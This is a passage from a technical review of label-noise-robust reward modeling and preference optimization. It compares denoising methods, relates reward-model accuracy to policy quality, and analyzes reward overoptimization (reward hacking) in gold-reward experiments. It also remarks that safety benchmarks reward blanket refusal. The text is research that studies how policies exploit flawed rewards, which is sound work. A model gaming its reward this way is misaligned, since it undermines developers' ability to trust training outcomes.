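| SelectiveRM: HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| SelectiveRM: UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
| SelectiveRM: PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.752 | 0.772 |
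| CleanRM: HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| CleanRM: UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| CleanRM: PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

SelectiveRM outperformed 15 earlier denoising methods, and CleanRM outperformed 20, including SelectiveRM. Both beat ordinary training by a large margin and the best earlier method by a modest one.

Neither paper reports how often its reward models rank two answers correctly, and R² is a poor substitute because it can change while the ranking stays the same. Suppose good and bad labels are each flipped 20% of the time. Ordinary training then produces a model that predicts 0.2 + 0.6p for an answer whose true probability of being good is p. This preserves the order of the answers but raises the mean squared error from E to E + 0.16 × (0.25 − E). SelectiveRM's error on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.057. A model with the same ranking but shrunken predictions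 would have an error of 0.088, and ordinary training had 0.089. On the other two datasets, shrinkage alone would raise the error by more than the observed difference. So, as far as these figures show, SelectiveRM may rank answers no better than ordinary training does.

CleanRM's ablation is relevant to the older dispute over whether to use the rDPO correction or the mixture likelihood. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the rDPO-style correction reached an R² of 0.689 with a single error rate for all answers. With separate rates for each answer, it reached 0.803, compared with 0.735 for the mixture's approach. Estimating the rates well mattered more than the choice of correction, and although rDPO's loss tends to overfit, this did no visible harm here. However, a small network with early stopping has a limited ability to memorize labels, so a fully trained reward model might behave differently.

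The paper doesn't report a simpler baseline, a small network trained only on the clean labels. On the two larger datasets, 5% of the data means thousands of clean labels, which might be enough to train one. The "clean" labels were also the datasets' own labels before flipping, whereas a developer would have to pay experts for them.

Neither paper tests its method on labels as collected, and both leave out HH-RLHF and SHP, the two datasets in which Cleanlab flagged the most labels. The first limitation is common. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), which proposes another reward-model method, describes randomly flipping the labels on a fixed share of pairs as the standard protocol.

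### From those reward models to policies

Both papers trained policies with GRPO for 20 steps, using reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. A DeepSeek model judged how often each policy responded safely to harmful requests from HarmBench, FFT and DAN. The table shows the CleanRM results for a Qwen3 8B policy. FasTEN and TrainRef are earlier methods that also use clean labels, and NDX is one that doesn't.

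| Reward model | R² | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.652 | 66.5% | 28.7% | 59.5% |
| FasTEN | 0.733 | 68.9% | 35.4% | 62.3% |
| NDX | 0.757 | 70.5% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| SelectiveRM | 0.769 | 72.7% | 43.2% | 66.1% |
| TrainRef | 0.771 | 74.9% | 44.3% | 67.8% |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 79.4% | 51.5% | 75.0% |

The better a reward model predicted the test labels, the safer its policy was. The order is the same on all three benchmarks, and again with a Llama 3.1 8B policy. The same relationship holds in the SelectiveRM paper for all four reward models, both policies and all three benchmarks. These results suggest that the methods improved the ranking of answers and didn't just shrink the scores uniformly. GRPO usually rescales the scores within each group of answers to a prompt, which would cancel most of a uniform shrinkage.

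The agreement is closer than expected, though, because some neighboring scores in the SelectiveRM paper differ by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, and chance alone should have swapped a few of them. On a Qwen2.5 7B policy, SelectiveRM's gains over ordinary training are 1.8 points on HarmBench and 2.6 on DAN, within the margins of error of about 2.7 and 3.5 points. CleanRM's gains of 13 and 15 points far exceed those margins.

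The judge's instructions also count any refusal of a harmful request as safe, so a policy trained with a reward model that favored refusing everything would get a perfect score on these benchmarks. Neither paper checks whether its policies still help with harmless requests.

### Random labels in graded feedback

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses as its labels get worse. They used graded labels, which record how much better one answer is than the other, from −3 to +3. Their loss function uses learned thresholds to divide the gap between the two answers' scores into these seven levels, with a middle band for answers that are about equal. It has no term for labeling mistakes.

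The researchers trained three models on each of two datasets, using the labels as collected, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs for reward models. Their preferred version had the highest average accuracy in three of the six cases. Simpler ways of using the grades, such as converting them to probabilities, did best in the other three.

They then corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels and retrained a Llama 3.1 8B reward model. In one test they replaced a share of the labels with random levels, and in the other they moved a share up or down by one level.

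| Labels corrupted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random level | 0.843 | 0.804 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.532 |
| Moved by one level | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.846 |

Accuracy fell by 8.6 points when half of the labels were replaced with random levels. This replacement reverses only about 21% of the labels and turns another 7% into ties, because a random level falls on the wrong side of zero three times in seven. Moving a label by one level never reverses it, since a slight preference becomes at worst a tie, which explains why shifting every label this way did no harm. The scores for these one-level shifts still vary by almost 4 points with no clear trend, so a single result could easily be off by 2 points.

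Afsharrad and colleagues did not train any policies. They say that accuracy with 25% random labels matches the clean baseline, but it is 3.9 points lower. They ran the noise tests only with their own loss, so the results don't show whether it resists errors better than an ordinary loss.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Outside the noise-aware papers, the link between accuracy and policy quality is weaker. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the most realistic test. They trained a language model separately with several reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

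One explanation is that RewardBench had become a poor measure of accuracy. Its wrong answers often contain deliberately inserted errors, which differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. Frick and colleagues instead collected 16,038 human votes, along with sets of 32 answers from the same model, which a program could mark right or wrong. Votes from thousands of people reduce the influence of any one annotator, and program-checked answers avoid noisy test labels.

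Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced the older benchmark with 1,865 harder prompts, most of them previously unused requests from real users. On most of these, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. One section uses prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to test whether a reward model scores right answers above wrong ones by more than the right answers' scores differ from each other.

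The new score closely tracked results in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. For PPO training, Malik and colleagues call the score only a helpful signal. They warn against simply taking the reward model with the highest score, because a policy could turn out much worse when its reward model was based on a model from a different lineage than the policy's own.

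A reward model's accuracy also depends on which answers are in the test. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores higher than the smaller Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2 (75.8 to 73.1), but lower on Frick and colleagues' program-checked answers (56% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%).

This may explain why the CleanRM results look much more orderly. Its reward models shared one architecture, one dataset and one starting point, and differed mainly in how they handled the flipped labels, so a more accurate one is likely to be better in general. Reward models from different developers differ in many other ways that affect the policy.

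### How an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy writes answer A half the time and answer B half the time, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second produces an update 50 times as large. The second model could also misrank thousands of answers that the policy almost never writes, and those errors would hardly affect early training.

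Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this argument precise in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the answers the current policy tends to write. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles it. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. The same reward model can also suit one policy and not another, because different policies write different answers.

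To test this, they treated an existing reward model as the true reward and used it to relabel UltraFeedback, so the labels contained no errors by that standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback's answers and the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their ranking. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they used each reward model to train a Pythia 2.8B policy.

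| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

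The compressed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models produced better policies than the true reward, though such gains can level off or reverse with longer training. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one epoch, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

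The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, since they come from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Among the other five, accuracy on the policy's own answers rose along with reward variance, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship varies with the reward models compared. In practice, it is better to measure accuracy on the policy's own answers, because the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on that dataset's answers but the least accurate on the policy's.

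High reward variance isn't enough to produce a better policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest gains in its own scores, but these gains didn't carry over to the true reward. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

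Score gaps can also get worse without any drop in accuracy. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes a version of DPO that learns from labels marking which of two preference pairs has the clearer winner. As the experimenters flipped more of those labels, one variant's accuracy on test pairs rose slightly, but its score gaps matched the true ones less closely.

Modeling label errors also changes the gaps between rewards, and not always helpfully. Random flips shrink large margins by a greater factor than small ones. On a common scale, a reward model trained on flipped labels without correction would therefore separate similar answers more strongly than a corrected model would. If a policy mostly writes answers of similar quality, correcting for flips could lower the reward variance and slow early training, even as it makes the ranking more accurate. CleanRM's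 policies show no sign of this after 20 steps, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which may have hidden it. A comparison using PPO, with reward variance measured on the policy's own answers, would be a better test.

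## Whether modeling noise reduces overoptimization

A reward model can rank held-out pairs well and still fail once a policy is trained against it, because training changes the answers the reward model has to score. This can lead to overoptimization, where the reward score keeps rising while true quality drops. Wrong labels are one possible cause, so a method that accounts for them might let developers optimize further before quality drops.

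### How optimization finds overrated answers

In best-of-n sampling, for example, one of the n answers scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. Increasing n produces more good answers to choose from, but also more extreme scoring errors.

Suppose the true quality of answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reward model A adds an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, to every score. Reward model B scores ordinary answers perfectly, but it gives a 5 to the one answer in 100 that has a defect making its true quality −1. The table shows averages for the chosen answer.

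| Answers to choose from | A: score | A: true quality | B: score | B: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.09 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.00 | −1.00 |

With reward model A, quality keeps rising as more answers are sampled, although only half of the apparent gain is real. With B, quality peaks at around 16 answers and then collapses, because a large sample almost always contains a defective answer that B overrates. This happens even though B ranks 98% of random pairs correctly and A only 75%. Overoptimization therefore depends less on how many errors a reward model makes than on whether it badly overrates answers that the policy can produce.

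Uniform label flips don't necessarily create such errors. With many similar pairs, they preserve the ranking, so best-of-n sampling would choose the same answers. Flips do more harm where labels are scarce. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the third option's score rises without limit, and a policy that maximizes the score picks that option even though its true reward is 0.

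More data may not reduce the damage from labeling errors that are concentrated in certain kinds of content. If annotators consistently prefer confident falsehoods, for example, more labels only reinforce that error in the reward model.

### Measuring it with a gold reward

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimization, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large "gold" reward model in place of the human. The gold model labels the training pairs, and a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels. The experimenter then optimizes a policy against the proxy and scores the policy's answers with the gold model to measure how true quality, as the experiment defines it, changes as the policy moves away from the reference model.

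With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning approximately follows

R = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times as large, at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

The labels in that experiment always matched the gold model's ranking, but the gold score still rose and then fell. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require label errors, because a small proxy trained on limited data is inaccurate enough to cause it.

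Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far the data can support optimization. In their theoretical model, answers have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s, and the gain over the reference model is at most

s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The gain is at most two standard deviations when K is 2, and at most four when K is 8. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further optimization can't raise the limit and may exploit the proxy's errors. Noisy labels don't change this limit, but they reduce the gain the proof guarantees.

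The test of the theory used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In the noisy version, 33.6% of labels differed from the gold ranking. The best gold score still grew roughly as the square root of log M, though the fit was slightly looser. However, the noise was generated with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the ordinary loss already accounts for, so the result is little help in predicting the effect of accidental labeling errors.

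### Averaging reward models and penalizing disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added labeling errors to the standard test. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the data and trained five proxy reward models on that same version, each with a different random starting point and data order.

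They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two methods are conservative, since an answer needs broad agreement among the proxies to score well.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three combinations improved the final gold score over a single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the plain average still overoptimized, but the two conservative scores did not. Under PPO, the conservative scores needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, while a single proxy needed 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it lowered its final score.

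The next table gives the share of prompts on which the combined score led to a better answer than a single proxy did, according to the gold model. In every row, the experimenters flipped 25% of the labels.

| Method and proxy size | Plain average | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
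| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, averaging alone accounts for most of the gain. The penalty matters more under PPO, perhaps because PPO shifts the policy toward overrated answers instead of choosing from a fixed set.

These gains don't depend much on label errors. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the variance penalty won 57.2% of best-of-n comparisons with clean labels and 58.2% with flipped ones. Under PPO, the figures were 60.2% and 63.0%, with standard deviations of about 3 points. The improvement in the gold score rose much more, from 30% to 75%, but some of that rise may come from dividing by a lower baseline.

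Label noise made overoptimization worse. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n sampling without label noise. The five proxies' scores also differed much more from the start when their training labels contained flips. During PPO, the variance between the proxies grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized their average score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Disagreement between proxies can therefore seemingly be used to detect some of the damage from random flips, presumably because each proxy memorizes them a little differently, but it can't be used to detect an error that all five learned from the same data.

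Validation loss predicted overoptimization poorly. Among the five proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

### Letting the labels soften during training

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's method, iterative data smoothing, starts with the recorded labels and revises them after each pass through the data:

new label = (1 − b) · old label + b · the model's current probability

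If the data contain many comparisons of two answers, the reward model learns their relative quality before the labels change much. If a comparison is rare, its label moves toward one half before the model learns a large difference between the answers. In the example with three options, the single comparison therefore has little effect, whether its label is right or wrong. The method gives rare comparisons less influence without estimating which labels are wrong.

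The method also depends on when training stops. If training ran to convergence, every answer would have the same score. A variant without this defect did worse in preliminary experiments. In the language-model experiments b was 0.7, so a recorded label kept 30% of its weight after one revision and 9% after two. After the first revision, the reward model was therefore learning mostly from its own earlier predictions.

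Zhu, Jordan and Jiao used a 6-billion-parameter gold model trained on Anthropic's HH data to relabel that dataset, again with Bradley-Terry noise and no fixed flip rate. They trained proxies of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy. The gold score began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary loss but kept rising with smoothing. They selected both reward models at their lowest validation loss, so the ordinary one wasn't simply overtrained.

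The improvement is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about whether modeling noise corrects labeling slips, because the labels contained none beyond what the Bradley-Terry model expects. The KL penalty was also only 0.001. A stronger penalty might have prevented the decline, as it did for Coste and colleagues' single proxy, though possibly with lower quality.

### A reward built from sparse features

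*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* describes the Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM), which changes the structure of the reward model so that the score is a weighted sum of hidden features. The features and weights cannot be negative, and the training objective favors solutions in which most are close to zero. This is meant to drop superficial cues such as length. BNRM represents uncertainty about the features and weights, but has no term for reversed labels.

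In the best-of-n test, the experimenters trained proxies based on two 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on 40,000 collected pairs, with no added flips. They sampled up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With the newer Gemma model, the ordinary proxy scored its own choices higher than the other two proxies scored theirs, but the gold model scored the ordinary proxy's choices lowest and BNRM's highest.

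The test of BNRM with 25% of the labels flipped measured only preference accuracy. With the older Gemma model, BNRM's lead over the ordinary loss on held-out pairs was 5.8 points with the flips and 5.4 points without them, so most of its advantage does not depend on the added errors. Some of it may come from tuning, because BNRM's learning rate was five times the baseline's in these runs. The higher learning rate could also explain why BNRM needed only a quarter of an epoch to reach an accuracy that the baselines struggled to reach in one and a half.

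The PPO results in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* are weaker than its reported averages suggest. The paper reports that training with BNRM raised the average of eight benchmarks from 62.8% to 75.0% for one Llama policy and from 55.7% to 62.3% for another, but the individual scores it lists for the two starting models average 67.5% and 62.1%. Measured from those averages, the first policy gained 7.5 points, much of it on a single trivia benchmark, and the second gained 0.2 points. Four of the five rival reward models did better than BNRM with the second policy.

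Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first BNRM policy and its starting model. On average, they preferred the policy's answer in 51% of cases and the starting model's in 31%. This comparison doesn't use a reward model as the judge, but training with an ordinary reward model might have produced a similar improvement.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO shows the same pattern even though it has no separate proxy reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured this using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The rise-and-fall formula for reinforcement learning also described how win rate changed with distance from the reference model. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d, the square root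 of that divergence, fit about as well.

Correcting the objective for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but it didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse. The policy can evidently exploit other biases after one known bias is removed.

Win rate depends on the distance d, so a new loss can appear better just by moving the policy to a more favorable point on the same curve. That is unlikely to explain Dr. DPO's lead with 40% of labels flipped. Wu and colleagues found that its KL divergence was 7.96, against 8.32 for DPO at the same β, a difference of only about 2% in d.

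The check doesn't show that Dr. DPO delays or prevents overoptimization, because it compares the two losses at only one divergence, 8. Dr. DPO could have the higher win rate there and still decline just as fast at larger divergences. Testing for a delay or prevention would require win rates for both losses at several divergences, preferably from repeated runs.

### Modeling errors or being cautious

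The evidence suggests that these methods help mainly by treating uncertain scores cautiously, which also guards against errors caused by small models and limited data. If they worked by modeling label errors, they should help much more when more labels are wrong, and mostly they don't. Flipping a quarter of the labels made little difference to the variance penalty's win rates or BNRM's lead in accuracy. Iterative data smoothing discounts rare comparisons whether or not their labels are correct. Label noise gives developers more reason to be cautious, but they can benefit from caution without estimating a flip rate.

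Modeling label errors can even push the policy further from the reference model. The correction used in rDPO widens the score gaps that random flips have shrunk, and under PPO, doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. The correction also increases variance, which could create more overrated answers when data are scarce. Label smoothing, used in cDPO, restrains the gaps instead. But in the BNRM experiments with the older Gemma model, it was slightly less accurate on held-out pairs than the ordinary loss, both with and without flips.

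None of the gold-reward experiments described here tests a loss with an explicit flip rate. A direct test would train three proxies on the same flipped labels, one with the ordinary loss, one with the mixture likelihood and one with the rDPO correction. It would then compare their gold scores at equal divergence, with an ensemble and a tuned KL penalty as baselines. Without such a test, the claim that modeling label errors reduces overoptimization rests mostly on results from methods that don't model those errors.

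Errors in the gold reward also limit these experiments. In the earlier example, a gold model that had learned B's mistake would also give the defective answers a 5. Both curves would then rise while true quality fell to −1. Coste and colleagues' random flips avoid part of this problem because the gold model never learned them, but the gold model may have learned other mistakes from its human labels.

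The risk is greater in the BNRM test, where the gold model appears from its name to have been trained on Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the proxies' training pairs. Any bias in those labels could have affected both the gold model and the proxies. Such a bias wouldn't always favor BNRM. Its scores depended less on length than the ordinary model's did, so a gold model biased toward long answers should have put BNRM at a disadvantage.

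Sample answers from Coste and colleagues' policies show that a gold score can miss factual errors. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on a single proxy named the right one, then repeated several times that it was a major hub. The policies trained on the two conservative scores gave less repetitive answers, which Coste and colleagues describe as strong. But one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown.

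## Whether the gains fade with larger models and datasets

Most of the experiments described so far used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer and at most a few hundred thousand preference pairs. Commercial developers work at a larger scale. Meta, for example, collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. If a noise-aware loss helps mainly because data are scarce or the model is small, its benefit could disappear at that scale.

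### What more data can fix

For rDPO, which corrects for a known flip rate ε, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best achievable reward is at most of the order of

1 / (1 − 2ε) · √(d / n)

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of parameters in the policy. Because n is inside a square root, offsetting the flips takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. The table applies this to 60,000 pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback.

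| Flip rate | Extra data needed | Clean pairs that 60,000 flipped ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 38,400 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 21,600 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 9,600 |
| 40% | 25 times | 2,400 |

These factors are only a rough guide for real language models. The proof assumes a log-linear policy, which amounts to training a last layer on fixed features, and a reference model whose answers cover those features well. For a full neural network, the bound on the policy's parameter error has a term that doesn't shrink as n grows. The bound also doesn't compare rDPO with DPO on the same flipped labels.

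In the example of a 90% preference with one label in five reversed, adding labels brings DPO's estimate closer to 74% and rDPO's closer to 90%, though rDPO's varies more. With five labels, the root-mean-square error is about 25 percentage points for both losses. With 50, it is 17 points for DPO and 9 for rDPO. This suggests that rDPO's advantage in estimating the strength of a preference should grow with the dataset. However, both losses rank the two answers by the majority of the labels, so a developer who needs only the right order gains nothing from the correction at any dataset size.

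Some losses, such as cDPO and the discounting methods, help partly by keeping the policy from memorizing individual labels. This benefit should shrink as the dataset grows, because a single wrong label matters less when more labels bear on each comparison.

More data fixes only errors that vary from one label to the next. The table shows how often a majority of labels favors the better answer when errors are independent.

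| Chance that a label is wrong | 1 label | 11 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 60% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

The error in the last row is systematic, so extra labels only make the wrong majority more certain. A dataset's average error rate can hide this problem, because one with 20% wrong labels overall can have 60% wrong on some kinds of pair. *Learning Where It Matters* introduced this type of error by flipping labels based on length to favor shorter answers, and Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO under those flips.

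Aouad and colleagues prove that more data also overcomes Bradley-Terry noise, which causes errors mainly when two answers are close in quality. They compare every pair of m answers once and score each answer by its share of wins. Since each answer appears in m − 1 comparisons, lucky and unlucky results average out. As m grows, the expected difference in true reward between the top-scoring answer and the best one shrinks to zero.

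Their experiment used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the best gold score grew slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so losing data lowers the score fairly little. If a 20% flip rate reduced 300,000 comparisons to the equivalent of 108,000, as Chowdhury and colleagues' factor implies, about 14% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 would be lost. A 40% flip rate would lose just under half. These figures are only indicative because they combine results from two different settings. The noisy runs also used only reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and the ordinary loss, so they can't show whether a noise-aware loss would have recovered part of the difference.

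### Pairs that are easy to tell apart

How much noise ordinary training can tolerate also depends on how well the model distinguishes the examples. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study a model whose internal representations of the prompts form two clusters. One response is correct for the first cluster and the opposite response for the second. A parameter γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the policy misorders almost no new examples until the flip rate comes within about

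(2 + γ)/γ · √(log N / N)

of one half, up to a constant, where N is the number of training examples. With looser clusters, the data requirement grows at least as fast as 1 / [γ²(1 − 2ε)²], ignoring logarithmic factors. This contains the same factor for flips as the rDPO bound, and halving γ multiplies the requirement by four. The analysis covers training that stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still fairly close to its starting value, so it leaves out most of the damage from memorization.

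Im and Li tested the theory on short statements that reveal whether a model has a given trait. They flipped up to half of the labels and trained three Llama models with DPO, IPO and SLiC. Accuracy fell less on "willingness to make acausal trades" than on "desire to remove safety precautions". The table shows the distance between the average representations of positive and negative examples for each trait.

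| Model | Removing safety precautions | Acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

On both traits, the 3-billion-parameter model was the least robust to flipped labels and the instruction-tuned model was the most robust. If larger models generally separate examples better, flipped labels harm them less, and a noise-aware loss has less harm to correct. This is a good reason to expect the gains to fade with size, but three models are too few to establish it. On the first trait, instruction tuning at a fixed size also increased the distance more than going from 3 to 8 billion parameters did. The task, choosing between two fixed responses to a statement, is also much simpler than judging two long answers.

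Im and Li suggest that developers measure this distance before training and, when it is small, use a noise-aware loss such as Dr. DPO. The advice is sensible, but they trained only with ordinary losses, so they haven't shown that Dr. DPO would help in those cases.

The gains could also grow with model size, because a larger model can memorize wrong labels more easily. *ADPO* (Wang, 2025) proposes a loss that trains toward graded targets measured relative to a reference policy. Its lead over DPO under heavy noise grew with network size, but the networks were tiny compared with language models, with a hidden width of 256. Wang's formula for standard DPO also leaves out the reference model, which the real DPO loss includes, so the baseline may have been weaker than DPO. The result is therefore weak evidence about language models.

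### Leads over DPO at different sizes

Two of the papers that introduced noise-aware losses tested them on a smaller and a larger model. The first two rows of the table come from Chowdhury and colleagues, and the other three come from Wu and colleagues. Each lead is the noise-aware loss's score minus DPO's.

| Loss | Smaller model | Lead over DPO | Larger model | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
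| rDPO | GPT-2 large | 2.1 | Llama 2 7B | 5.4 |
| cDPO | GPT-2 large | −3.9 | Llama 2 7B | −6.6 |
| Dr. DPO | Pythia 2.8B | 2.3 | Llama 2 13B | 4.6 |
| rDPO | Pythia 2.8B | −2.2 | Llama 2 13B | 1.5 |
| cDPO | Pythia 2.8B | −2.9 | Llama 2 13B | −5.5 |

None of the leads over DPO shrank, and rDPO went from behind DPO to ahead of it in Wu and colleagues' tests. But cDPO also fell further behind DPO in both papers, so the larger models may have produced larger differences of every kind. Chowdhury and colleagues' results fit this explanation. rDPO's improvement over the starting model was 1.10 times DPO's on GPT-2 large and 1.12 times on Llama 2, so nearly all of the growth in its lead reflects larger improvements under every loss. Some of the growth may also come from the change of judge, from a Llama 2 chat model for GPT-2 to GPT-4 for Llama 2.

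Dr. DPO's lead doubled from 2.3 to 4.6 points, which is harder to explain this way. However, distinguishing between leads of those sizes would take about 7,000 test prompts for each model, if the results are independent. Wu and colleagues report no flip rate for the 13-billion-parameter results, so those models were presumably trained on the labels as collected.

Differences between model families can easily hide an effect of size. In Xu and colleagues' UltraFeedback test with 20% of labels flipped, FA-DPO beat DPO by 10.5 points on Pythia 1B, 2.2 on Llama 3.1 8B and 15.6 on Mistral 7B. The gain shrinks with size if we compare only Pythia and Llama, but grows if we compare only Pythia and Mistral. Fujisawa and colleagues' Hölder-DPO led by 5.1 points on a model with 8 billion parameters and 4.5 points on one with 12 billion, which is no real change.

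More recent papers have not generally used larger models, probably because of cost. Kim and colleagues ran their UltraFeedback experiments on a 40-gigabyte GPU, two examples at a time. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* reports using eight consumer graphics cards and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its losses are computed from rankings of several answers instead of pairs. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no added label errors, the ordinary ranking loss identified the best answer 50.1% of the time, the two robust versions 48.0% and 48.3%, and an ordinary loss on pairs 45.2%. Getting more information from each prompt made a bigger difference than robustness, which slightly reduced accuracy.

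A better test would train several sizes from one model family, up to 30 billion parameters or more, on the same labels and tune every loss separately at each size. Otherwise, a value of ε or β' chosen on a small model may transfer to larger ones as poorly as Mahadik and colleagues' DPO settings did.

### The margin term in Llama 2 and Llama 3

In one commercial case, Meta changed its preference loss and later reversed the change after scaling up. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators marked which answer was better and whether it was significantly, slightly or negligibly better. The developers subtracted a margin inside the reward model's loss, as Wang and colleagues later did, and made the margin larger for clearer preferences. Meta compared two sets of margins with the ordinary loss on held-out helpfulness labels.

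| Margins, from clearest preference to near-tie | Accuracy, "significantly better" | Accuracy, "negligibly better or unsure" | Accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain was at most half a point. The developers held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches, so the helpfulness test had at most 14,000. Two models tested on separate samples of that size would need to differ by more than 1.1 points to rule out chance, although testing both on the same comparisons lowers that threshold somewhat. The margins also pushed the scores toward two extremes, and the developers warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a shift.

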